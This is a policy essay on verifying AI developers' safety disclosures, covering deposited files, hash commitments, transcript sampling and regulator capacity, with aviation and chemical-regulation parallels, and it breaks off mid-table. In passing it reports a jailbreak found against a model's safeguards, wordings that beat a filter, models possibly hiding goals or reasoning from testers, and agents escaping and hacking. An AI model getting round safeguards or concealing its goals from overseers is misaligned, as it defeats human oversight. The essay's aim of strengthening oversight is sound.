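An accurate confidential file does not correct a misleading public account. In medicine, the correction came when outsiders could see a list of the trials and the regulator's judgement of each one. Companies' reporting also improved after they had to register their trials publicly. Policy 0070 added detail that specialists use, but a few lines per trial would have revealed most of what misled doctors about antidepressants.

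AI developers may already be more honest than drug companies were. METR compared Anthropic's public and private reports and found the public one misleading in emphasis, but that is a single case from a company that invited the scrutiny. The AI Office could find out by repeating Turner's study with the Model Reports it holds. Its staff would list every test in each report, record whether the developer's system card mentions it, and note whether the two documents support the same conclusion. They could publish the totals without revealing any test questions or scores.

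## Ways to tie the summary to the deposited file

If the AI Office compared its Model Reports with the public system cards, it would learn how often summaries mislead, but only after people had relied on them. Other remedies work earlier. The file's holder can write or check the summary, an executive can sign to vouch for it, the developer can list what it left out, and outside evaluators can publish their objections. A cryptographic fingerprint can show whether anyone has changed the file since release.

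### A summary that the holder writes or approves

The most direct remedy is for an official to read Model K's file and write the public account, as FDA reviewers do for approved drugs. An official with no commercial interest in the model would probably report the 53% next to the 44%. Alternatively, the developer could write the summary, and the official could check each statement against the file before agreeing to it.

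Comments on a draft can improve it considerably. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers a report on whether Anthropic's models might undermine the company's work in ways that lead to catastrophe. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. After Anthropic revised its report and answered questions, the review listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR could only comment, so an official who could refuse approval would have more influence.

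That power could also slow publication. If officials took a month to approve a summary, the developer would have to delay the model or release it without one. A workable compromise might be to let the developer publish the summary on the day of release and give the holder 15 business days to attach a correction. The holder should also state that it checked the summary against the file but did not test Model K.

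An approval has to refer to one exact version. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 February and 3 March, and promised another review if changes to the public text affected its opinions. The model can change too. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

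### A signed statement

A cheaper remedy is to require a senior executive to sign a statement that the summary is accurate, with a personal penalty for knowingly signing a false one. American law has required something similar for listed companies' financial reports since 2002. The penalty gives the executive a strong reason to ask the testing team difficult questions before signing.

The statement's usefulness depends on its wording. Model K's executive could truthfully sign that every figure in the summary was correct, because the model did score 44%. A better statement, which the executive could not honestly sign, would say that the summary gives the highest score from any run of each test it mentions and that no other result in the file crossed a danger threshold.

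The list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm in 2025 is a good template because it is specific. In one item, Anthropic had to say whether the model had abilities that could be reached only by methods Anthropic had not shared with METR. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, since they might notice a mistake.

One answer turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, so a penalty for lying would not have prevented it. METR had also wanted to check the answers in private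 interviews with staff, but had interviewed only one person by the time it published.

### A numbered list of cuts

AI developers could explain their redactions in tables like those the EMA requires from drug companies. The companies fill in one table per document, and each entry begins with the page number and section title. The EMA tells them not to remove whole paragraphs or pages. In the first year of publication, it accepted only 24% of the commercial redactions that companies proposed. Companies proposed such redactions in only seven of 46 later Covid-19 procedures, perhaps because they had learned from this or had less they wanted to redact. The EMA accepted some of the redactions in three of those seven.

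A list for Model K could follow the same pattern. Here the developer has marked up the full page from its file instead of writing a fresh summary:

| No. | What the developer removed | Reason given | Date to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One sample question | It names a pathogen and a method | None |
| 2 | Three wordings that beat the filter | They may work on other models | Six months after the repair |
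| 3 | One test score | ? | ? |

The third row is the useful one. The developer would have to publish the score, invent a reason for withholding it, or leave the row out, and an official with the file would notice a false reason or a missing row.

Outsiders with access can also check the stated reasons for redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines five redactions. For each, METR considered what Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was right, whether the cut was fair to the public, and whether it affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property, but one of them contained commercially sensitive material that was not intellectual property. METR thought the label on the fifth should mention operational security as well as public safety. It accepted all five cuts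 overall, but thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside.

Even an informal list of what was removed helps. Sato, who works at METR, answered an online question by listing what had been removed from its report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions.

A list of cuts covers only text that someone wrote and then removed. Anthropic told METR some things in private messages that were never in its risk report, and METR did not assess whether each of them belonged there. A list of cuts would also miss what Model K's two-sentence summary leaves out, because the developer wrote the summary from scratch and cut nothing. The list should therefore cover every test and result in the file and mark each as published, summarised or withheld.

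### A right to dissent

External evaluators who have seen the file could also have the right to add a page to the summary. The developer could ask them to remove hazardous details, but not opinions. The evaluators on Model K might write that they considered the 53% run the better test and would have done more testing before release.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report shows that such a dissent can be precise. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers. It also objected that the main evidence for limits on the model's independent abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's staff. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had no reason to suspect that a well-informed outsider accepted the conclusion but found some of the supporting arguments weak.

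So far, developers have allowed dissent by agreement. Anthropic checked METR's 2025 review for confidential information before publication, changed nothing, and agreed to link to it. METR says the companies that took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no editorial control either. Even with a legal right to dissent, evaluators would need enough access to disagree on an informed basis. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU Code promises them "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

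The right is also useless if nobody examines the file. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't. METR reviewed part of that report anyway.

### A fingerprint of the file

All these remedies depend on officials later reading the same file that existed on the day of release. A developer that kept the file on its own computers could quietly improve it after an accident. Cryptography makes such changes easy to detect.

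A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same document always gives the same hash, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the document, or to find two documents with the same hash. The developer can therefore publish the hash at release and keep the document secret. If it reveals the document later, anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches the published one.

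Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives its two essential properties. It is hiding, meaning that it leaks nothing about the document, and binding, meaning that the developer can't later substitute another one. A plain hash of a short document may not be hiding, because an outsider who guessed that the full text was "Model K scored 53%" could hash that sentence and check whether the hashes matched. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to each document before hashing it, and reveals the number only with the document.

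Anthropic already uses hashes on a large scale for software flaws. More than 99% of the flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview were still unrepaired when Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) announced the findings in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They published hashes of documents describing some of the flaws, and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger (2026) contained 7,349 hashes. As each case proceeds, the company adds the flaw's severity, and finally the software's name and a description. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company marks withdrawn entries and never deletes a hash.

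The ledger also has two weaknesses that a scheme for safety files should avoid. First, the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date when the company computed the hash, so it doesn't prove timing. A developer should send the hash to the holder, or to an independent timestamping service, on the day of release. Second, a hash can't force anyone to reveal a document. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten entries that were still closed after the company's 90-day limit. Anthropic had revealed many more by November, but the company chose when.

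### Model K's four documents

If the developer made one hash of the whole file, it could prove something about the test scores only by revealing everything, including the three wordings that beat the filter. A hash tree solves this problem. Suppose Model K's file consists of four documents. The developer hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair until only one is left. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters:

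| What the developer hashes | Result |
|---|---|
| Test results | 7c1e |
| Transcripts | a94b |
| Safeguard tests | 03fd |
| Reasons for release | e258 |
| 7c1e and a94b together | 5b60 |
| 03fd and e258 together | d817 |
| 5b60 and d817 together | **91ac** |

The last hash, 91ac, is the root. The developer prints it in the public summary, and the holder recomputes it from the deposited file and confirms that the two match.

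A year later, a court orders the developer to show what the test results were on the day of release. The developer reveals that document, with its random number, and two hashes, a94b and d817. A reader then does the following:

1. Hash the test results, which should give 7c1e.
2. Join this to a94b and hash the pair, which should give 5b60.
3. Join that to d817 and hash the pair, which should give 91ac.

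If the final hash matches the root in the old summary, the developer hasn't altered the test results. The reader sees the 53% but learns nothing about the transcripts, the three wordings or the reviewers' disagreement. The method also works for large files, because doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to the proof, so a file with 128 documents would need seven.

The root can't prove that the file was complete or true. If the developer had left the 53% run out of the file, the remaining documents would still produce a valid root, and a forged transcript can be hashed like any other. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty".

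The developer can reduce the first problem by committing to a list of planned tests before running them, much as drug companies register trials. Officials could then ask about any test on the list that had no result in the file. But the developer could still run a test secretly and add it to the list only if the result was good.

### How many transcripts to read

An official who has the right file still can't read all of it, and the five random samples that the EU Code requires for each test will probably miss a fairly rare behaviour. If 5% of the transcripts show the model doing something dangerous, the chance that none of the five samples includes one of them is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

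For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the official needs to draw enough transcripts (n) that the chance of missing every time is at most 5%, or 0.95^n ≤ 0.05. So n must be at least log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95, which is about 58.4 and rounds up to 59 transcripts.

| Transcripts drawn | Chance of finding at least one if 5% are dangerous | If 1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% |
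| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures assume a very large set of transcripts. Model K's test has only 120, one for each question, and the official never draws the same one twice, so the official needs slightly fewer draws. If six of the 120 were dangerous, 47 draws would be enough.

Five samples are also too few to estimate reliably how common a behaviour is. Model K correctly repaired a failed procedure in two of its five samples, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85% for the true share.

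The holder should draw the samples, because nobody reading the report can tell from five transcripts whether the developer drew them honestly. Suppose Model K repairs procedures in 40% of its transcripts. A random batch of five would then contain no repairs about 8% of the time (0.6^5), so a developer that kept redrawing would get one after about 13 tries on average, which would take a computer a second.

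A hash tree allows a fair random sample even when the developer keeps the transcripts. The developer numbers all 120 transcripts and publishes the root of their hash tree. The official then chooses 59 numbers at random, and the developer hands over those transcripts with the hashes needed to check them. The developer can't swap a bad transcript for a better one, because the replacement wouldn't match the published root.

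### Proving a score without showing the test

Sampling can't show whether the developer ran Model K or a weaker model that would give safer answers. An official could run the test instead, but would then need access to the model, and the developer may see the questions. Researchers are trying to avoid both problems with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

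Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version in *Attestable Audits*. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave and the auditor loads an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result and a signed record containing hashes of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log. Customers who later use the model through another enclave can check that it is the one that got the published score.

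The team tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which is far smaller than current frontier models, on 500 questions from each of three standard benchmarks. They had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, where it scored 51% on a test of general knowledge. The uncompressed model scored 59% on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU.

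Time may be a bigger obstacle than cost. If Model K were this small and generated 10,000 tokens for each of the 120 questions, running the test in the enclave would cost about $70 instead of $1.44 and take seven and a half days instead of under two hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that use GPUs to be only about five times as expensive as ordinary processing. In 2025, however, such an enclave could not span several GPUs, which the largest models require. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker, and someone who broke into the enclave could steal both the model and the test.

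Other designs would prove more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special devices in AI hardware that could confirm that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training, which would make it harder to leave a run out of the file. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, would remove the need to trust a chip maker. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that the time and memory required vary greatly with the model's design and the length of the text. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that researchers had demonstrated such proofs only for small models, that the cost for a frontier model was still orders of magnitude too high, and that none of the four vendors it studied sold them.

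Even a perfect proof covers only the questions in the test. Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer who knew the test data in advance could obtain a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The developer should therefore commit to the finished model before the holder chooses new questions.

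## Does the authority read what it holds and act on it?

A matching hash proves that the archived file is the one the developer made on the day of release, but it doesn't ensure that anyone opens it. For the disclosure of Model K's 53% figure to protect anyone, an official has to find the figure, understand why it matters and have the power to act on it, preferably before many people are using the model.

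The EU's AI Office, the American testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute are the obvious public bodies to read the full safety files and act on them. Only the AI Office has a routine right to developers' reports. The other two mostly test models that companies give them access to, but they would probably receive the files under a scheme that deposited them in Washington or London.

### Thirty-eight people in Brussels

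In July 2026 a Commission official said the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall, in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

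Whether 38 people are enough depends on how much they have to read. Suppose a Model Report covers 20 tests and officials read 59 transcripts from each to catch fairly rare behaviours. At 15 minutes a transcript, the reading would take 295 hours, or more than seven weeks for one person. Thirty such reports a year would occupy five or six people full time, which the unit could manage. But the record of an AI agent's work on a long task can run to hundreds of pages. If each transcript took two hours, the unit would need about 44 people for the reading alone, more than its entire staff, and rerunning any tests would add to that.

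The unit has also struggled to hire. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying a Politico report, says the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. But the unit can draw on outside expertise. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the Office has appointed Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser, and that a panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work.

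Until August 2026 the Office could do little if a company refused. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that Anthropic had not given it access to Claude Mythos Preview after four or five meetings. The British institute had already tested that model.

The Office now has much stronger powers, set out in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is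 higher.

### Four months of enforcement

The Office used the first of these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes its questions about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their special duties.

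The harder test was the summer's break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). So the authority did get early information, but it came from the companies themselves and after the damage was done.

In October the Commission formally asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Model Reports should already have covered this. Perhaps they lacked detail, or perhaps officials wanted an answer the company could be fined for if it was false.

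On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Five months from an incident to a formal case is fairly quick for a regulator, but a developer can release several models in that time.

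The Commission may also have to defend its authority in court, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. On the Commission's reading, officials could investigate an escape but might struggle to demand evidence that would have warned them of it.

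Political pressure is harder to measure. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million competition fine for Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". No public evidence shows that such pressure has changed a decision about an AI model, but the officials who read the Model Reports don't make the final decision on whether to confront an American company. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges EU leaders to use their full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, since the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

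### An American centre without a permanent director

The American centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress the centre could use more, since its experts could easily earn higher pay in industry. A bill before the House would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

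The centre's leadership has been less stable than its budget. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in as director.

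Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House had already made the centre stop issuing public reports. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a story in The Information, describes a plan for three senior officials to report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while defenders say the centre may gain money and influence by being closer to the president.

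Those who defend moving three officials to the White House have a point, because the centre had very little influence where it was. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models a few days before the Commerce Department's directive led to their suspension in June, but that its findings hardly affected the decision. The same department thus had a team that could evaluate a dangerous model and the legal power to stop it, but the people using the power barely consulted the team. The move might fix that, but it would not protect a tester whose result the White House disliked.

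### What the British institute couldn't check

Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. Mint's *AI oversight* puts it at about £66 million a year, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026. The Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, and Transformer puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ mostly because Transformer includes a loan in the American total, which brings it to about $15 million for the year.

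The money has produced results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. The Code's drafting chairs recommended copying how the institute hires. It sends recruiters to California, pays technical staff far more than is usual in government, and makes offers quickly.

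But the institute has no legal power over developers, and the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 exposed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute found the model the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks. It could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, a job that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI planned to sell a version to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests.

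The institute's experts tested those safeguards and found a universal jailbreak after six hours. OpenAI said it had since fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. The institute could not properly test that version, so it could not confirm the fix.

OpenAI may well have fixed the flaw. It also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts, so the filter was not its only protection. But the institute had tested only a version that nobody would use. Depositing the full file would have helped only partly. Officials could have read the account of the repair, but they would still have needed the finished model to try the attack again. The institute had no power to delay the release, so it could only state publicly what it hadn't been able to verify.

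| December 2026 | EU AI Office | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 38 safety staff | $10 million a year, plus a loan | About £66 million a year, plus a further £120 million promised |
| Who leads it | Safety unit has had a permanent head since January 2026 | An acting director | Close ties to the prime minister's office and the intelligence services |
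| Can it demand evidence? | Yes, since August 2026 | No | No |
| Can it stop a release? | The Commission can order a restriction, withdrawal or recall | No, though other officials have used export controls | No |
| Does it publish findings on particular models? | No regular reports | Not since June 2026 | Yes |

The body with the best testers has no power. The most powerful one has been hiring slowly and has not yet ordered a company to change a model. Some regulators in other industries had more staff, more experience and full legal authority, and still failed to see or act on the evidence they held.

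### The 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original version worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed two kinds of sensor reading to act, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights revealed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing made the software more powerful. It could now act on one kind of reading, from a single sensor, and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

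The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's test-flight staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspectors that they did not. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

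Boeing did much of that work itself. The FAA has long authorised some of a manufacturer's employees to check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, while the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. By late 2016, according to the inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing.

In such a system, safety evidence can fail to reach the authority. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that several of the Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but nobody told the agency. The committee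 also obtained a 2016 survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department found in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was effective overall, and no regulator could hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. But the FAA chose what to delegate partly from an outdated description of MCAS. If its certification engineers had known about the more powerful version, they might have kept that part of the review.

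The FAA also hesitated when it had the facts. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, later than China and the EU. The aircraft did not carry American passengers again until the end of 2020.

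Congress changed the rules that December. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about such systems, including significant changes to them. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

AI models can change much faster than aircraft. If Model K's developer had written its risk assessment before the 53% run, officials could have read an accurate account of a weaker system than the one on sale.

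### Fourteen challenges a year

Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to deal with companies that marked almost everything as secret. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. It can claim confidentiality for parts of the notice, and for many years it could often do so without giving reasons.

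In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an EPA estimate that about 95% of these notices contained information the company claimed was confidential. The EPA could challenge these claims only case by case, and it challenged only about 14 a year. Companies usually dropped a claim once officials questioned it. This suggests that companies would have dropped many of their claims if questioned, though it doesn't prove that most were baseless, because officials presumably picked doubtful ones to challenge.

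By 2010, the identities of about 17,000 of the roughly 84,000 chemicals on the EPA's inventory were confidential. The agency's inspector general concluded that year that its procedures favoured protecting companies' information over giving the public access to health and safety studies. Companies could get this result without misleading the agency, because the EPA had to do extra work only if it rejected a confidentiality claim.

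In 2016 Congress reversed that default:

| | Before the 2016 reform | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for secrecy | Often none unless the EPA asked | Required for most claims at the start |
| Review | When the EPA chose | Within 90 days, for nearly all claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others |
| How long a claim lasts | Indefinitely | Ten years, unless the company justifies it again |
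| A new chemical on which the EPA makes no finding | The company could start production after 90 days | The company has to wait for a finding |

Companies had to report which chemicals they still made or imported, and to ask again if they wanted a name to stay secret. In 2021 the EPA announced that almost 400 chemicals would lose their confidential status. At least one company had reported making each of them without asking for secrecy, so officials didn't have to argue over whether the names were trade secrets.

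Congress had given EPA officials a duty to decide, but passing the law did not ensure that they applied it correctly or had enough trained staff. In 2019 a federal appeals court found that the EPA had failed to ask companies whether a competitor could identify a chemical by analysing the product, although the law made that a condition of secrecy. In 2023 the GAO reported that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals, partly because it had planned its workforce poorly.

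### Updates, objections and the power to stop

An authority can act properly only if its information is accurate, so the developer has to keep that information up to date. The FAA's engineers relied on an old description of MCAS, and the British institute tested safeguards that OpenAI then replaced. The AI Office is in a better position than either of them because the Code requires signatories to update their Model Reports after significant changes. A company that lends a model to the American or British testers has no similar duty. It would be sensible to also require the developer to send the authority the final version of any safeguard that officials have broken, with enough access to attack it again.

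Staff also need the skill to contest what a company tells them, and managers who will support them when they do. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists, who worried that debris from an engine failure could cut the MAX's rudder cables. The American AI centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but an expert who has watched two directors leave within months may be careful about which results to press. In Brussels the obstacle is more likely to be time, because an official with a dozen reports to read will be tempted to accept a developer's explanation of why its score fell below the threshold.

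Finally, someone has to be able to stop the release. The FAA had that power throughout but was slow to use it, and the EPA challenged only a handful of the thousands of claims it could have rejected. In both cases, the company could carry on if officials did nothing. Congress corrected this for new chemicals by requiring companies to wait for a decision before starting production. In the EU, companies can release AI models without waiting for a decision, so an official who falls behind doesn't delay the release, and people outside the authority may not notice.

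Making every release wait for approval would be drastic, and a small office could hold up harmless models for months. It might work better to require a wait only when a model crosses the developer's own danger threshold in any run. The holder would then have ten business days to ask questions before release, and would have to record its answer in writing. Under this rule, Model K would have waited two weeks, while a cheaper version of an old model would have gone on sale at once.

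### Would publication do any better?

Supporters of a deposit can reply that publication doesn't give anyone the power to act either. Transformer's readers learned within days that nobody independent had verified GPT-5.5's final safeguards, but the model stayed on sale. The scientists who reanalysed Study 329 couldn't make the journal withdraw the original article. If Model K's full file were on the internet and no regulator existed, biologists could complain about the 53%, but the developer could keep selling the model.

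That is correct, and it is a good argument for building a capable authority whatever companies publish. But a regulator's failure to act can do more harm when the finding is secret, because outsiders don't know there is anything to respond to. When the finding is public, customers can choose another model, insurers can raise their prices, and legislators can ask the regulator why it did nothing. Foreign regulators can also act, as China and the EU did with the MAX.

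The case for a deposit depends on who holds the file. A strong AI Office might justify leaving a good deal out of the public summary, because officials could find the mistakes that outsiders would have found. A centre with $10 million, no permanent director and no public reports justifies leaving out much less. Until a holder has shown that it can find such mistakes, the developer should publish anything that carries little security risk, including test scores and thresholds.

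### A record that outsiders could check

A holder could show that it works without opening any of its files. It would publish a few figures each year:

| Figure | What readers could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, and days until officials finished reading each | Whether officials read them while the model is still new | A quick skim counts as reading |
| Corrections to reports and public summaries after officials' questions | Whether staff find mistakes | Trivial corrections inflate the total |
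| Claims of secrecy examined and rejected | Whether companies have to justify their redactions | A low rejection rate may mean that companies ask for less |
| Tests that officials ran again, and how often the result differed | Whether the developers' scores are reliable | Officials may choose the easiest tests |
| Models that the holder delayed, restricted or withdrew | Whether it uses its powers | Zero may mean safe models or a timid office |
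| Cases in which managers overruled technical staff | Whether experts can object | Staff may stop objecting |

The most informative figures would be those that take the holder some effort to produce. Any office can report that it received 30 Model Reports, but if it also reran ten tests, got a different answer in three and made the developers correct their summaries, it would give the public a reason to trust it with the rest.

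Outsiders still couldn't verify the figures themselves, so an independent body should check them. The GAO and the inspectors general could describe what went wrong at the EPA and the FAA because they had access to confidential records and didn't answer to the officials running the programmes. The European Court of Auditors, which examines how well EU bodies do their work, could fill this role for the AI Office.

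Such an auditor could also test officials directly. With a willing developer's help, it would prepare several realistic Model Reports containing known mistakes, such as a high score buried in an appendix or a safeguard that no longer matched its description. Officials would know that some of the year's reports were tests, but not which ones. The auditor would then publish how many mistakes the officials caught and how long it took.

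## Can the deposit be kept secret, and when should it be opened?

A hacker could take over the account of any official, adviser or auditor who can open Model K's file. Developers who object to a deposit for this reason have a point, because hackers have stolen companies' confidential documents from regulators before.

### Two thefts from regulators

In December 2020 hackers copied documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine from a server at the regulator, the European Medicines Agency. According to BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020), nobody had broken into either company's own systems.

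Some of the documents soon appeared on the internet. RAPS's *Cyberattack* reports that a security firm found more than 33 megabytes of files on a forum. EMA said the documents included confidential emails about its assessment of the vaccines, and that the hackers had altered some of the emails in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. One privacy expert thought the changes were made by someone who wanted to discourage vaccination.

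A thief could do the same with Model K's file, for instance by changing the 53% to 93% before leaking the page. If the developer had published a hash at release, it could prove which page of scores was genuine. But it couldn't prove this for the hazardous transcripts without publishing them, so an independent expert would have to compare the two versions in private.

The theft from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, was for profit. Companies file their results through the SEC's EDGAR system and can first send a test file to check that the system will accept the real one. Some test files contained companies' actual, unpublished earnings. SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker copied such files in 2016 and passed them to traders, who made at least $4.1 million by trading ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements. *U.S. Brings Multiple Charges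 over 2016 SEC Data Hack* (Laursen, 2019) notes that the SEC did not disclose the breach until September 2017.

The companies could have tested the system with invented numbers, so some of the stolen information did not need to be there. A holder of AI files should likewise collect only what its staff will use. The year's delay would be much worse for an AI developer. If someone stole the three wordings that beat Model K's filter, the developer would want to start retraining the filter that day. The EU Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and it would be reasonable to hold the AI Office to a deadline at least as short when someone steals a developer's file from its systems.

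### What each extra copy adds

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 2% chance of having its copy stolen in any one year. If there are five holders and their risks are independent, the chance that no copy is stolen that year is 0.98^5, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 10%.

| Number of holders | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in ten years |
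|---|---|---|
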